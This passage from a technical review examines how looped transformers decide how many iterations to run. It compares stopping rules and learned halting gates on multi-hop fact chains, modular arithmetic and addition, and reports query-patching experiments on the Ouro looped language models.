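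Those two models had also trained on chains of different lengths, so Kohli and colleagues repeated the test with training data limited to 12 hops. The six-loop model then reached 14 hops, while the eight-loop model and the model with sampled loop counts both reached 19. The largest number of loops used in training therefore seems to matter more for extrapolating to longer chains than whether the number varied.

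But accuracy eventually falls if a model keeps looping. Kohli and colleagues measured this decline with the answer margin, which is the model's score for the correct entity minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong entity. At every chain length, the margin rose to a peak and then shrank as the model kept looping, though it shrank much more slowly in the model with sampled loop counts. The peak was also lower for longer chains, so their correct answers are easier to lose. This limits how much extra loops can help. For the model with sampled loop counts, going beyond 15 loops brought no further improvement on chains longer than those in training.

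Feeding the query back in at every loop, as Huginn does, did not solve the problem. Overthinking also makes required depth harder to measure, because an answer counts only if it stays correct through the last loop tested. An answer that becomes correct at loop 4 and wrong again at loop 20 has a required depth of 4 in a 10-loop test but no required depth in a 40-loop test. Required depth is therefore meaningful only alongside the maximum number of loops tested.

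### Stopping when the prediction is settled and confident

Kohli and colleagues first tried the KL rule from Huginn, which stops when the prediction hardly changes from one loop to the next. It often stopped too early, because a prediction can also stay the same when the model has not yet found anything. They therefore added a second condition based on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers:

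H(p) = −Σ p(x) × ln p(x)

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. With 200 equally likely entities, it is ln 200, or about 5.3. The combined rule stops the loop only when the KL divergence is below 0.01 and the entropy is below 3.

Suppose a model works on a long chain and splits whatever probability it doesn't give to the correct entity evenly among the other 199.

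| Loop | Probability of correct answer | KL from previous loop | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | | 5.30 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 5.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 3.06 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.0006 | 0.78 |

The KL rule alone stops at loop 2, when the model's prediction is still uncertain. The combined rule also checks entropy, which is high at that point, so it continues to loop 5. The correct answer first becomes the most likely one at loop 3, so the combined rule runs two more loops than needed. Any rule of this type normally runs some extra loops, because confirming that the prediction has stopped changing takes at least one more.

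The average number of loops followed the number of hops more closely under the combined rule than under the KL rule alone, and the overall results were better. The combined rule also worked reliably in all three training runs with sampled loop counts. This is good evidence that a simple rule can give longer chains more loops when the model takes more loops to become confident on them.

Queries with more hops need more loops in these models, but the models use more loops on them only because of a stopping policy added after training. During training, a two-hop query and a twelve-hop query in the same batch got the same number of loops, and there was no reward for stopping early, so the increase is not evidence that the model learned to allocate its loops.

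It is also unclear how necessary the entropy condition is, because the KL threshold of 0.01 is 20 times Huginn's 0.0005. In the example above, Huginn's threshold would have prevented the stop at loop 2 without the entropy condition. A stricter KL threshold might therefore have avoided some of the early stops, though not those where the prediction doesn't change at all.

An entropy of 3 is equivalent to an even choice among about 20 entities, assuming natural logarithms. Requiring entropy below 3 rules out near-random guesses, but it would still let a model stop when it only slightly favors the wrong entity. On chains that are too long for the model, the entropy may never fall below 3, so the model would loop until it reaches the cap. These failures would raise the average number of loops on long chains without producing correct answers. An average for each chain length also can't show whether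 the model stopped at the right loop on individual queries.

### Why the same chain can take a different number of loops

Massoli and colleagues ran the released models with forced exits and recorded the first loop at which at least 80 percent of answers were correct. The model trained with six loops reached this level at loop 4 for six-hop chains and loop 6 for twelve-hop chains. The model trained with sampled loop counts reached it at loop 2 for six-hop chains and loop 5 for twelve-hop chains. On six-hop chains, the first model therefore averaged 1.5 hops per loop and the second averaged 3, although both had a four-layer block and were trained on the same kind of task.

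One possible reason is that when a model always trains with six loops, only the answer after loop 6 affects the loss, so training doesn't reward finishing a six-hop query early. Training does reward this if the model sometimes has to answer after two loops. But the two released models also differed in the longest chains they trained on, 13 hops for one and 22 for the other.

Massoli and colleagues therefore trained new models of both kinds and compared them when each had just learned 13 hops. Most of the difference disappeared. Models with sampled loop counts needed up to one fewer loop than the others on chains of two to six hops, and up to one more on chains of 11 to 13. After further training on up to 19 hops, these models solved the same chains in fewer loops, so required depth can depend on training as well as the number of hops.

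Even a single hop can take very different numbers of loops. In another experiment, Massoli and colleagues trained looped models on invented biographies and asked for single facts, such as a person's birth city. They measured how much information about the answer could be read from the hidden state after each loop, and recorded when this amount reached 95 percent of its final value.

| People in the training data | Model with 4 loops | Model with 8 loops |
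|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 loops | 3.8 loops |
| 50,000 | 3.0 loops | 5.5 loops |
| 100,000 | 3.8 loops | 6.7 loops |

All of these are one-hop questions. The answers emerged later when the model had more facts to store, and doubling the number of loops nearly doubled the time they took to emerge. The answers were almost equally readable by the end in every case, so the slower models did not end up with more knowledge. When training instead applied a loss after every loop, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was available after the first loop.

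Sesodia and colleagues saw a similar effect with facts in the prompt. Their model read the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, together with a starting node and the number of hops to follow. The intermediate nodes became readable one after another over successive loops, at a pace that depended on how many loops the model had rather than at a fixed rate of one hop per loop. In the ordinary 32-layer network that also solved the task, only the starting node was readable in the first 25 layers on a four-hop query. All three intermediate nodes and the answer appeared between layers 26 and 30.

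The number of loops per hop is thus a property of a trained model, and we learn little about the questions by comparing it across models. Comparing short and long chains within one model is much more informative, because the weights, the number of stored facts and the training schedule are the same for both.

### A task that fixes the number of steps

Chen tested a Universal Transformer on a graph task that fixes the required depth by restricting attention so that information can cross only one link per loop. In the chain s → a → b → c → r, information about s needs four loops to reach r. Before then, a model that answers by comparing the states of s and r can't tell whether a path connects them.

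Chen trained an ACT model, whose ponder time rose far too slowly, and a one-layer looped model with no halting rule. The sec­ond model's training queries had one to five hops, and the number of loops varied randomly between five and eight. On queries of up to eight hops, its accuracy was at chance with one loop too few and nearly perfect once the number of loops matched the number of hops. The model failed on ten-hop queries however long it ran, but wider models could solve them, so the limit came from the model's capacity.

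Extra loops rarely hurt this model, even when it runs 20. Its update rule initially keeps about 88 percent of the previous state at each loop, which probably helps it retain an answer it has already found. Overthinking therefore isn't inevitable in looped transformers. But it is also easier to avoid on Chen's task, because the answer is only yes or no, while the models of Kohli and colleagues must keep one of 200 entities ranked above the rest.

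The exact match between loops and hops comes from the restriction on attention. In a third task, Chen removed it and gave the model shuffled sentences about family relations, mixed with irrelevant ones. On five-hop questions, accuracy rose from 69.8 percent after one loop to 81.7 percent after twelve, but it no longer jumped at a particular number of loops. These are also yes-or-no questions, so guessing gets half of them right, compared with one in 200 when there are 200 possible answers. Many correct answers after only a few loops may therefore be luck, which would make the required depth look smaller than it is.

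The graph task also exposed a problem with training a model to answer after every loop. When Chen gave the loss on these intermediate answers a weight of 10 percent, the model got 69 percent of twelve-hop queries right after a single loop. Information can't travel twelve edges in one loop, so the model must have been using statistical clues, perhaps the number of links in the graph. With a loss only on the final answer, accuracy after one loop was exactly 50 percent, which is chance. The model trained to answer after every loop learned the clues instead of the real procedure, so accuracy on ten-hop queries with enough loops fell from 84 percent to chance.

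PonderNet and similar methods also apply a loss at many loops, so their models could learn the same kind of shortcut. Forced exits alone would not reveal the shortcut, because an early correct answer makes the required depth look low whether or not the model followed the chain. In Massoli and colleagues' experiments on biographies, a loss at every loop made answers available sooner with no apparent harm, but those questions had only one hop, so there was no chain to bypass.

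### Supplying the number of loops in advance

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, set the number of loops for each training example to the number of steps it required. Their tasks included parity, copying and binary addition, for which they could write down a procedure that repeats one simple step. For parity, each step processes one more digit, so the model ran five loops on a five-digit string and six on a six-digit string before the loss was applied to its answer.

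The training data contained no intermediate results, but the same block had to produce a finished answer after different numbers of repetitions for strings of different lengths. This favored learning a step that works at any length. After training on strings of fewer than 20 digits, the models handled longer strings better than transformers trained to predict one token at a time.

The number of loops rises with length in these models because the researchers set it that way. This also requires knowing the right number of loops for every training example, which is rarely possible for ordinary questions. Kohli and colleagues chose not to assume that this number is known, and longer chains in their experiments still took more loops.

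At test time, Fan and colleagues either supplied the correct number of loops again or used the model's confidence to choose it. In the second case, they ran the model to a preset maximum and then selected the loop at which it had been most confident in its output. This removes the need to know the length of the computation, but it doesn't save any loops, because the model always has to run to the maximum.

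## Modular arithmetic: learned gates against confidence rules

Kohli and colleagues' looped models had no exit gate, so their experiments could not show whether a gate trained along with the network works better than a rule added afterwards. Popescu and colleagues compared the two approaches on small looped transformers that evaluate arithmetic expressions. The trained gates stopped later on harder expressions, but a simple confidence rule, applied to a model trained without a gate, reached 95 percent accuracy with about half as many loops.

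### Arithmetic from memorized tables

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed the task, called MANO, to test whether a model can combine facts stored in its weights. An expression uses addition, subtraction and multiplication on numbers from 0 to 22, and all arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Each operator comes before the two things it combines. The expression

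+ × 5 7 − 3 9

therefore means (5 × 7) + (3 − 9). The product is 35, which leaves a remainder of 12. The difference is −6, which is equivalent to 17. Their sum is 29, so the answer is 6, and the model has to give it without writing down 12 or 17.

Each operator has only 23 × 23 = 529 possible pairs of inputs, so a model can learn all three as tables with 1,587 entries in total. An operation is then a lookup of a stored fact, much like a hop, and 12 and 17 correspond to bridge entities.

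Allen-Zhu's version begins each expression with a token that gives the number of operations. Popescu and colleagues left this token out so that a gate could not get the difficulty from a label. The length still indicates the difficulty, since an expression with n operations has 2n + 1 symbols. Their expressions had up to ten operations, with equal numbers of examples for each count, and their models looped a four-layer block at most six times.

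### The states and the exit rule

Popescu and colleagues use "trajectory" for the sequence of states a looped model passes through, and "readout" for any rule that picks an exit from that sequence. Training a gate jointly with the network changes both the trajectory and the readout. They train their gates with PonderNet's objective, which weights the loss at each loop by the gate's probability of stopping there. If the gate gives ten-operation expressions a 2 percent chance of stopping after loop 1, the loss on that loop's answer gets only 2 percent of the weight, and training does little to improve the answer. Because the early answer stays poor, training tends to keep the probability of stopping there low.

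Fixed-weight supervision removes this dependence. The training loss is

L = π₁ℓ₁ + π₂ℓ₂ + … + π₆ℓ₆

where ℓₜ is the loss on the answer after loop t and the weights πₜ are the same for every expression. Popescu and colleagues tried equal weights of 1/6 and several sets of geometric weights that favor early loops. The most successful set was about 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17, where the last loop gets whatever weight remains. These models learn to answer after every loop but learn nothing about when to stop.

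The researchers add the stopping rule after training. The margin rule stops at the first loop where the leading answer's score exceeds the runner-up's by some threshold, which they choose on separate data. With a threshold of 4, an expression with margins of 1.5, 3.2 and 6.8 stops at loop 3, and one with a margin of 7 at loop 1 stops there. The KL rule can't stop at loop 1 because it needs two predictions to compare.

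### The cost of 95 percent accuracy

The table gives the average number of loops each combination needed to reach a given accuracy. "Geometric" refers to the weights above, which are also the prior for the gates in those rows. The two-layer gate replaces the usual single layer with a small network.

| Training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, equal | Same loop for all | 4.50 | 6.00 | not reached |
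| Fixed weights, equal | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Fixed weights, geometric | Same loop for all | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed weights, geometric | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Single-layer gate, equal prior | Gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Two-layer gate, equal prior | Gate | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |
| Single-layer gate, geometric prior | Gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
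| Two-layer gate, geometric prior | Gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

Much of the advantage comes from training. With geometric weights, stopping every expression at the same loop took 2.5 loops on average, already slightly fewer than the best gate's 2.8. The margin rule cut this to 1.38, and rules based on entropy or the probability of the top answer did almost exactly as well.

Popescu and colleagues picked the best KL penalty strength for each type of gate, which gave the gates one advantage in the comparison. The stated number of runs is three, but some averages probably leave out a run that never reached the target, because three whole numbers can't average 4.50 or 2.50 and two can. The gap between 1.38 and 2.80 is still large compared with the reported spread between runs, which was 0.16 for the margin rule and 0.30 for the gate.

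One model with geometric weights reached 100.0 percent accuracy on the test expressions with an average of 1.26 loops. It must therefore have stopped after one pass through the four layers on at least 74 percent of them. Expressions with eight or more operations make up more than a quarter of the test set, so some of those also needed only one loop.

Rules that halt once the model settles did worse on the same model. The KL rule averaged 2.32 loops. A rule based on how far the hidden state moved averaged 5.80, and checking that rule made the model slower than running all six loops.

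### Later exits without better answers

The gates did respond to difficulty, moving probability from early loops to later ones as the number of operations rose. The exits alone would suggest that the models had learned to use more loops on problems that needed them.

When forced to exit in early loops, the gated models were often less accurate than the fixed-weight models, and most of their improvement came in late loops. The difference was largest on the hardest expressions, which the fixed-weight models could often answer early.

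In one gated model, the gate stopped after an average of 1.59 loops and the model got 75.4 percent of expressions right, compared with 76.1 percent when it ran all six loops. The gate was quite a good stopping rule, since it saved more than four loops on average while losing less than a percentage point of accuracy. But the model still got about a quarter of the expressions wrong at the last loop, which shows that a gate can work well even when the model's answers are poor. Other gated models reached 95 percent accuracy.

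Later exits on harder inputs are therefore not evidence that the extra loops do useful work. Suppose a gate stops after loop 2 on easy expressions and after loop 5 on hard ones, but accuracy on the hard ones is 60 percent when the model is forced to exit at either loop. The exits then track difficulty even though the three extra loops don't improve accuracy. Even if accuracy rose between loops 2 and 5, this might be because training had concentrated the work in the later loops. The fixed-weight models had the same architecture and did the same work in earlier loops.

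The fixed-weight models produced this pattern without a learned gate. Expressions with more operations stayed uncertain for longer, so the margin rule also gave them more loops. The rank correlation between the number of operations and entropy was 1.00 with equal weights and 0.98 with geometric weights. Correlations this high almost certainly compare averages for each operation count, so individual expressions may vary a good deal. The same ordering appeared on expressions with more than ten operations, which the models had not seen in training.

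### New gates on frozen states

To find out whether the gates or the states were at fault, Popescu and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted new gates to them. The new gates could pick an exit but not change any state or answer.

On states from fixed-weight training, the new gates came close to the accuracy of the last loop at a much lower average depth. On states from joint training, the same kind of gate did no better than the gates it replaced, which suggests that the main problem is the states from joint training.

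As the KL penalty in the gate's loss gets stronger, the gate's probabilities approach the prior, and in the limit the loss becomes the fixed-weight loss. The states should then be as good as those trained with fixed weights, but the gate treats every expression alike, so it is useless as a stopping rule. A weak penalty is also risky, because Wu and colleagues found that PonderNet's loss worked in their language models only with a strong one. Training the states with fixed weights and fitting a gate afterwards avoids this tradeoff.

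Joint training does not always fail on this task. Moosa and colleagues trained their halting method on MANO expressions with 3 to 16 operations. Accuracy was nearly perfect throughout that range, and average depth rose with the number of operations. During training, they drew one exit at random for each token and computed the loss there. On average, this also weights each loop's loss by the gate's probability of exiting there, so it can't easily explain the better result. Their block had only one layer and could run for 14 loops, and their models saw at least three times as many training examples. Average depth first rose to near the maximum and fell only after the model had learned the task, so the later loops had time to become useful before the gate began to stop earlier.

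The gates also did well in Popescu and colleagues' check on parity, with strings of 1 to 40 bits. All versions got between 98.7 and 99.6 percent right. The fixed-weight models with a confidence rule averaged 1.24 to 1.30 loops and the gated ones 1.42 to 2.37. On this easier task, joint training cost some extra loops but almost no accuracy. (On the pretrained Ouro language models, too, the contest between gates and simple rules was much closer than on MANO.)

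### When confidence is misleading

Confidence rules need suitable training too. Massoli and colleagues tried one on their models that recall facts about invented people. The models trained only on the answer after the last loop got about 80 percent of questions right at full depth. With 100,000 people to remember, a rule that stopped at 50 percent confidence ended after 1.2 to 1.3 loops, and accuracy fell to 4 percent in the four-loop model and 1 percent in the eight-loop model. None of the thresholds tried kept accuracy within half a percentage point of full depth.

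Training on the answer after every loop, with equal weights, made confidence much more reliable. At full depth, these models got about 70,000 questions wrong, and their confidence reached 99 percent at any loop on only seven of them. The rule still wasted loops. At that threshold it used on average 2.2 of four loops and 3.9 of eight, although stopping every question after the first loop would have lost at most about half a point of accuracy. The margin rule's success on MANO therefore probably depends on training with a loss at every loop, and the rule might do badly on a looped model trained in the usual way.

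### Learned halting on longer additions

The best case for learned halting comes from *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition* (2026), in which Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee of the University of Hamburg trained a one-layer looped transformer to add two decimal numbers. They used PonderNet's loss with a separate halting decision for each token. Each number starts with its lowest digit, so 23 + 18 = 41 becomes 32+81=14, and the model writes the answer one digit at a time. It receives no position signals, so its input doesn't directly show which digits share a place value.

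The models could add numbers well beyond the lengths in training:

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers with over 99% of answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 13 digits |
| 20 digits | 34 digits |
| 40 digits | 72 digits |

The number of loops grew roughly in line with the length of the answer and kept growing past the training lengths. There is also good evidence that the loops did something useful, which exit depth alone could not have shown. When Ibrahimli and colleagues read the model's prediction after each loop, the correct digit usually became readable only at a particular loop, which came later for later digits. The probability of halting rose after the digit had become readable.

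For comparison, Ibrahimli and colleagues trained a version that always ran 40 loops, without the halting unit or PonderNet's loss. It learned numbers of up to 20 digits but did far worse on numbers of 21 to 30. They conclude that learned halting helps the model handle longer numbers, though they note that the comparison rests on a single run.

### Why halting helped with addition

In the addition experiment, PonderNet's loss trained the answers after many different loops, whereas the 40-loop version apparently trained only the final answer. Removing the halting unit therefore also removed the training of earlier answers. On MANO, the fixed-weight models kept that training and lost only the gate. Without a similar model for addition, we can't tell whether the benefit came from learning when to halt or from learning to answer early.

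The 40-loop version may also have run out of loops. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to combine a list of rearrangements and report the running result at each position. The models solved a constant number of positions per loop, close to the training length divided by the number of training loops. Models trained with two loops per position solved half a position per loop, and those trained with one loop for every four positions solved four per loop.

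If addition followed this pattern, a model with 40 loops for numbers of up to 20 digits would learn to solve about half a digit per loop. A 30-digit sum would then take about 60 loops, but the fixed version had only 40. In one group of Zhang and colleagues' models, accuracy on lists of 32 items rose from 69 percent with 8 loops to 97 percent with 16, so a shortage of loops can look like a failure to learn. The pattern may not carry over to addition, since their parity models never solved fewer than 1 to 1.5 positions per loop. Running the 40-loop version for more loops would be an easy test.

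The two tasks also differed in how useful a halting rule could be. The four-layer block could finish most MANO expressions in one loop out of six, so a gate had few extra loops to allocate and could do harm by making the early answers worse. The one-layer block needed dozens of loops for long sums, and the number varied widely with length. Popescu and colleagues mainly measured how much computation a model needed to be accurate within the trained range, while Ibrahimli and colleagues measured how far a model could go beyond that range. Learned halting doesn't guarantee that a model can go beyond it. Moosa and colleagues' models failed sharply on MANO expressions with more than 16 operations, as did a looped model without adaptive halting and an ordinary transformer.

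### Operations and digits compared with hops

Answer length is a poor measure of the number of hops. A carry into a column can affect the carry out of it only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens for 10 of the 100 possible pairs. Most long sums therefore contain many short chains of carries and no long one. The model also writes each digit before it moves to the next, so it can determine the carry from the previous column's two digits and the digit it wrote there. If the previous column was 3 + 8 and the model wrote 1, the carry must be 1.

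So the later digits don't need a longer chain of hidden steps to work out their carries. But without position signals, the model has to work out which digits to add, and that may be harder further along the number. Ibrahimli and colleagues found that a digit's position became readable from the hidden state at around the same loop as the digit itself, so the model may use the extra loops mostly to find the right position.

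The number of operations is a better substitute, because each operation retrieves a stored fact and may need the result of an earlier one. But the operations form a tree, and those on separate branches can run at the same time. In the example, 5 × 7 and 3 − 9 don't depend on each other, so the longest chain contains only two of the three operations. With ten operations, the longest chain can have four to ten. If the expressions are split at random, as in Allen-Zhu's version, its average length is about 5.6 for ten operations and 3.8 for five, so doubling the operations lengthens the chain by less than half.

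Some of the work also happens before the model reaches the answer. In the version of Moosa and colleagues' model that sets each token's depth in advance, operators right after a completed part of the expression got the most loops, with more loops for larger parts. Their formula fitted to these depths gives about five loops for the minus sign in the example and about 1.4 for the multiplication sign. This would make sense if the model worked out 5 × 7 at the minus sign. The exit depth at the answer would then not count the loops spent on that part of the chain.

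A cleaner test would compare expressions with the same number of operations but different shapes. Seven operations always take 15 symbols, but the longest chain of dependent operations is three in a balanced tree and seven if each operation needs the result of the one before. A halting rule that tracks the longest chain should run for more iterations on the second shape, while one that tracks length or the number of operations should run for the same number on both.

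## Two-hop questions in the Ouro looped language models

Most experiments with exact hop counts used small models trained on a single task. Mu and Wang ran one on Ouro, a family of looped models trained on ordinary text, and paired every two-hop question with one-hop questions about the same facts. One loop was enough for nearly all the one-hop questions, but many two-hop questions took two or three. They also learned a good deal about what the extra loops contribute by moving parts of the computation from one loop to another.

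### A stack of layers run four times

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro in two sizes, one with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers and the other with 2.6 billion and 48. Unlike Huginn, which loops only its middle layers, Ouro loops the whole stack, so four loops take the text through 96 or 192 layers. The same output layer can turn the hidden states into a prediction after every loop, which makes it easy to force the model to exit at a chosen loop. Ouro also has a trained exit gate, which Mu and Wang ignored.

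The two model sizes share their early training. Zhu and colleagues began with a 24-layer model and eight loops, but the training loss kept jumping, so they cut the loops to four. They then duplicated the model's layers to make the 48-layer version and continued training both.

Extra loops improve Ouro's accuracy on almost all tasks. On MMLU's exam questions, the smaller model scored 41 percent after one loop, 60 after two, 67 after three and 67 after four. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right ending for a passage, its score rose from 55 to 74 percent. A rise in two-hop accuracy would be little evidence by itself that extra hops need extra loops, because answers read after the first loop may be poor for any kind of question.

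Zhu and colleagues argue that loops help a model use its knowledge rather than store more of it, citing differences between MMLU subjects. Accuracy on elementary mathematics rose from 31 percent after one loop to 79 percent after four, while accuracy on "global facts" rose by only 8 percent of its starting value. But accuracy on high school psychology, which depends heavily on recall, doubled from 42 to 84 percent. Accuracy improved least on moral scenarios, where Huginn's exit rule had used 3.5 more loops than on high school mathematics. Huginn is a different model, but this is another reason not to assume that an exit rule uses more loops where they help.

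### Three-hop questions about invented people

Zhu and colleagues also ran a multi-hop experiment with small models trained from scratch. Their dataset, adapted from a design by Yao and colleagues, has 500 invented people in five groups of 100. Each of 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "teacher", links a person to a random member of the next group. That gives 100 × 20³ = 800,000 three-hop questions of the form "Who is the teacher of the instructor of the teacher of Bob?", which the models must answer without the facts in the prompt.

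The models had six layers and ran them once, twice or four times. They trained on 2.5 to 25 percent of the questions, and Zhu and colleagues tested them on 3,000 others. With the same amount of training, models with more loops needed fewer distinct questions to learn the task. With 120,000 questions, they also learned faster.

The comparison with an ordinary 24-layer model, which does as much computation as six layers run four times, is less clear. The four-loop model did better than the 24-layer model. The two-loop model did worse than the 24-layer model with 100,000 questions and better with 120,000, but Zhu and colleagues suspect that the 24-layer model did poorly with 120,000 because of chance or poor tuning. The experiment shows that loops help with chaining, but because every question had three hops, it doesn't show whether longer chains need more loops.

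In theory, the number of loops could grow much more slowly than the number of hops, even when many of the facts are in the weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that a one-layer looped transformer can decide whether a path connects two entities in a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the path length. But the construction needs two numbers in the hidden state for every entity, so Ouro's hidden state of 2,048 numbers has room for 1,024 entities. The proof also assumes a kind of attention that Ouro doesn't use.

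### One hop and two hops in the same scene

Each of Mu and Wang's prompts describes four people, four boxes and four colors in eight sentences, such as "Box D contains blue" and "Bob has box D". The pairings are random, so the model can't answer from general knowledge. The two-hop question is "What color is in Bob's box?", and the bridge entity is box D. Two other prompts describe the same scene but ask the single-hop questions "Which box does Bob have?" and "What color is in box D?" The model's answer is whichever of the four boxes or colors it ranks highest, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time.

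These are the accuracies on 400 scenes per model:

| Model | Question | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | Two hops | 58.3% | 76.3% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| 1.4B | Person to box | 97.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1.4B | Box to color | 95.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| 2.6B | Two hops | 65.3% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| 2.6B | Person to box | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
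| 2.6B | Box to color | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The one-hop questions are a matched control, which the bAbI results lacked. If the first loop processed the scene poorly, the model would get the one-hop questions wrong too.

Some of the correct two-hop answers after loop 1 are probably lucky guesses. Assuming each model guesses evenly when it can't solve a question, the smaller model solved about 44 percent of the two-hop questions in the first loop and the larger one about 54 percent. Most of the remaining questions took the larger model one more loop, while the smaller model often needed two. The number of layers doesn't fully explain this difference. The smaller model has been through 48 layers after two loops, as many as the larger model after one, but it answered 76 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 65 percent for the larger model.

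The smaller model answered at least 25 of the 400 two-hop questions correctly after loop 3 but incorrectly after loop 4. By the strict definition, these questions have no required depth within four loops. Mu and Wang measured all their gains at loop 3 and did not investigate the drop at loop 4.

To find out how much of the improvement is specific to chaining, they compared the questions within each scene. Let d₂ be the change in the two-hop answer between loops 1 and 3. It is 1 if the answer goes from wrong to right, −1 if it goes from right to wrong and 0 if neither happens. With dₐ and d_b as the same changes for the two one-hop questions, the composition gain is the average over all scenes of

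d₂ − max(dₐ, d_b)

A scene counts in full toward the composition gain if only its two-hop answer improves, and not at all if a one-hop answer also improves. This gain was 28.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 33.0 for the larger, compared with raw two-hop gains of 35.5 and 34.2. So most of the improvement came from chaining the facts rather than from finding each one more reliably.

The question's wording is unlikely to explain the result, at least in the larger model. In a later test, Mu and Wang asked "What color is in box D which Bob has?" This question has the same length and answer as the two-hop question, but it names the bridge entity. The larger model answered 96.5 percent of such questions correctly after one loop.

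Ordinary models also struggle to chain two facts in a single pass. Allen-Zhu trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, then gave them three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question that required combining one birth year with one statement. Only the largest transformers beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. They scored about 50 percent, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

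The first loop's failures may partly reflect Ouro's training. Zhu and colleagues trained the model jointly with its exit gate, and on modular arithmetic, joint training shifted computation to later loops. With different training, the same architecture might answer more two-hop questions in its first loop.

### Moving queries from loop 3 to loop 1

Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from the text. In each head, the position that needs information produces a query, which determines what to look for. Each earlier position has a key, which determines how well it matches the query, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Ouro uses the same weights in every loop, so a query from loop 3 can be used in the same layer and head in loop 1.

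Mu and Wang took 600 new scenes and selected the two-hop questions that a model got wrong after loop 1 and right after loop 3, which gave 245 questions for the smaller model and 223 for the larger. They recorded the loop-3 attention queries at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, and ran loop 1 again with these in place of its own queries in every layer. They left all keys and values from earlier in the prompt as loop 1 had computed them.

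With the new queries, the first loop answered 89.8 percent of these questions correctly in the smaller model and 96.9 percent in the larger. With loop-3 queries from a different example, accuracy was 23.7 and 20.6 percent, about the same as guessing. The repair therefore depends on the content of the specific query. The first loop had already stored the facts in a usable form, but the end of the prompt did not yet have a query that could retrieve the right one.

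Mu and Wang chose the loops, layers and position before the first run, whereas Biran and colleagues counted a query as repaired if back-patching worked for any pair of layers. But Mu and Wang's method supplies a separate late query at every layer, so it doesn't show that a single state passed between loops would be enough.

The repair is much weaker in the smaller model than the percentages suggest. Its first loop never produced a color when it had to write the answer itself, with or without the new queries. The new queries only changed which of the four colors it ranked highest, usually by a small margin. The larger model's first loop, given the new queries, wrote the correct color for 89.6 percent of 202 such questions. The smaller model's required depth would therefore be higher if only written answers counted.

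### Bridge entity or finished answer

The late queries come from a loop in which the model already has the answer, so they might carry that answer back to the earlier loop. Mu and Wang tested this by moving loop-3 queries from one scene into loop 1 of another. Both questions asked about the same person, who had a different box in each scene.

Suppose the first four lines of the receiving scene put red in box B, blue in box D, yellow in box C and green in box A, in that order, and Bob has box D. In the scene that supplies the queries, Bob has box A, and the third line puts red in box A. If the queries carry the finished answer, the model should answer "red". If they carry the bridge entity, box A, the model should look up that box in the receiving scene and answer "green". If they only point to the third line, it should answer "yellow".

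| Answer | In the example | 1.4B, own queries | 1.4B, swapped | 2.6B, own queries | 2.6B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the receiving scene | Blue | 56.3% | 15.5% | 68.0% | 9.0% |
| Follows the other scene's bridge | Green | 10.5% | 45.0% | 10.3% | 48.0% |
| Copies the other scene's answer | Red | 15.3% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| Follows the line position | Yellow | 17.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% | 34.8% |

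The swapped queries most often made the model look up the other scene's box in the receiving scene, as a second hop should. They rarely made it copy the other scene's answer. But the lookup accounts for less than half of the answers, and about a third of the larger model's answers followed the line position. Mu and Wang did not vary the order of the lines independently of the boxes, so they can't fully separate the two explanations.

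### Keeping parts of the computation at loop 1

Inserting late queries shows what is enough to repair an answer. To see what the normal improvement depends on, Mu and Wang held one part of the computation at its loop-1 value while the model ran all its loops, then measured how much of the two-hop gain remained at loop 3.

| Held at its loop-1 value | Gain kept, 1.4B | Gain kept, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
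| Queries at the end of the prompt | −12% | −14% |
| Keys of the two relevant facts | 72% | 54% |
| Values of the two relevant facts | 1% | −62% |
| Keys and values of the two relevant facts | −2% | 41% |
| Keys and values of all earlier text | 35% | −6% |

A negative number means that accuracy fell below its loop-1 level. Holding the same parts at unrelated positions left the gain almost untouched.

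Without updated queries, the extra loops gave no benefit on two-hop questions. To check whether holding the queries fixed damaged retrieval in general, Mu and Wang repeated the test with the question that names the box. Holding the queries fixed lowered the larger model's score by 35.0 points on the two-hop question but only 4.8 on the question that names the box. The smaller model's scores fell by 38.2 and 21.2 points, so in that model the updated queries also matter for ordinary lookups.

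The facts also have to change between loops, which seems to conflict with the earlier repairs. Late queries worked well with first-loop facts, but when Mu and Wang inserted the late keys and values of the two relevant facts into loop 1 without late queries, they repaired only 26 percent of the errors in the smaller model and 33 percent in the larger. One possible explanation, which Mu and Wang mention but did not test, is that the model needs the updated facts to construct the late query but can then answer it using the first-loop facts.

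Holding values probably hurts performance partly because it mixes old and new states. In the larger model, holding only the values hurt performance much more than holding both keys and values, and it also lowered the score on a one-hop question by 39.8 points.

Together, the tests suggest that the model can already find Bob's box in the first loop and that later loops use that result to search for the box's color. The tests don't show where the model works out the bridge entity. They also don't address the late-bridge problem, because every layer can read facts that are in the prompt.

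### Other wordings and natural questions

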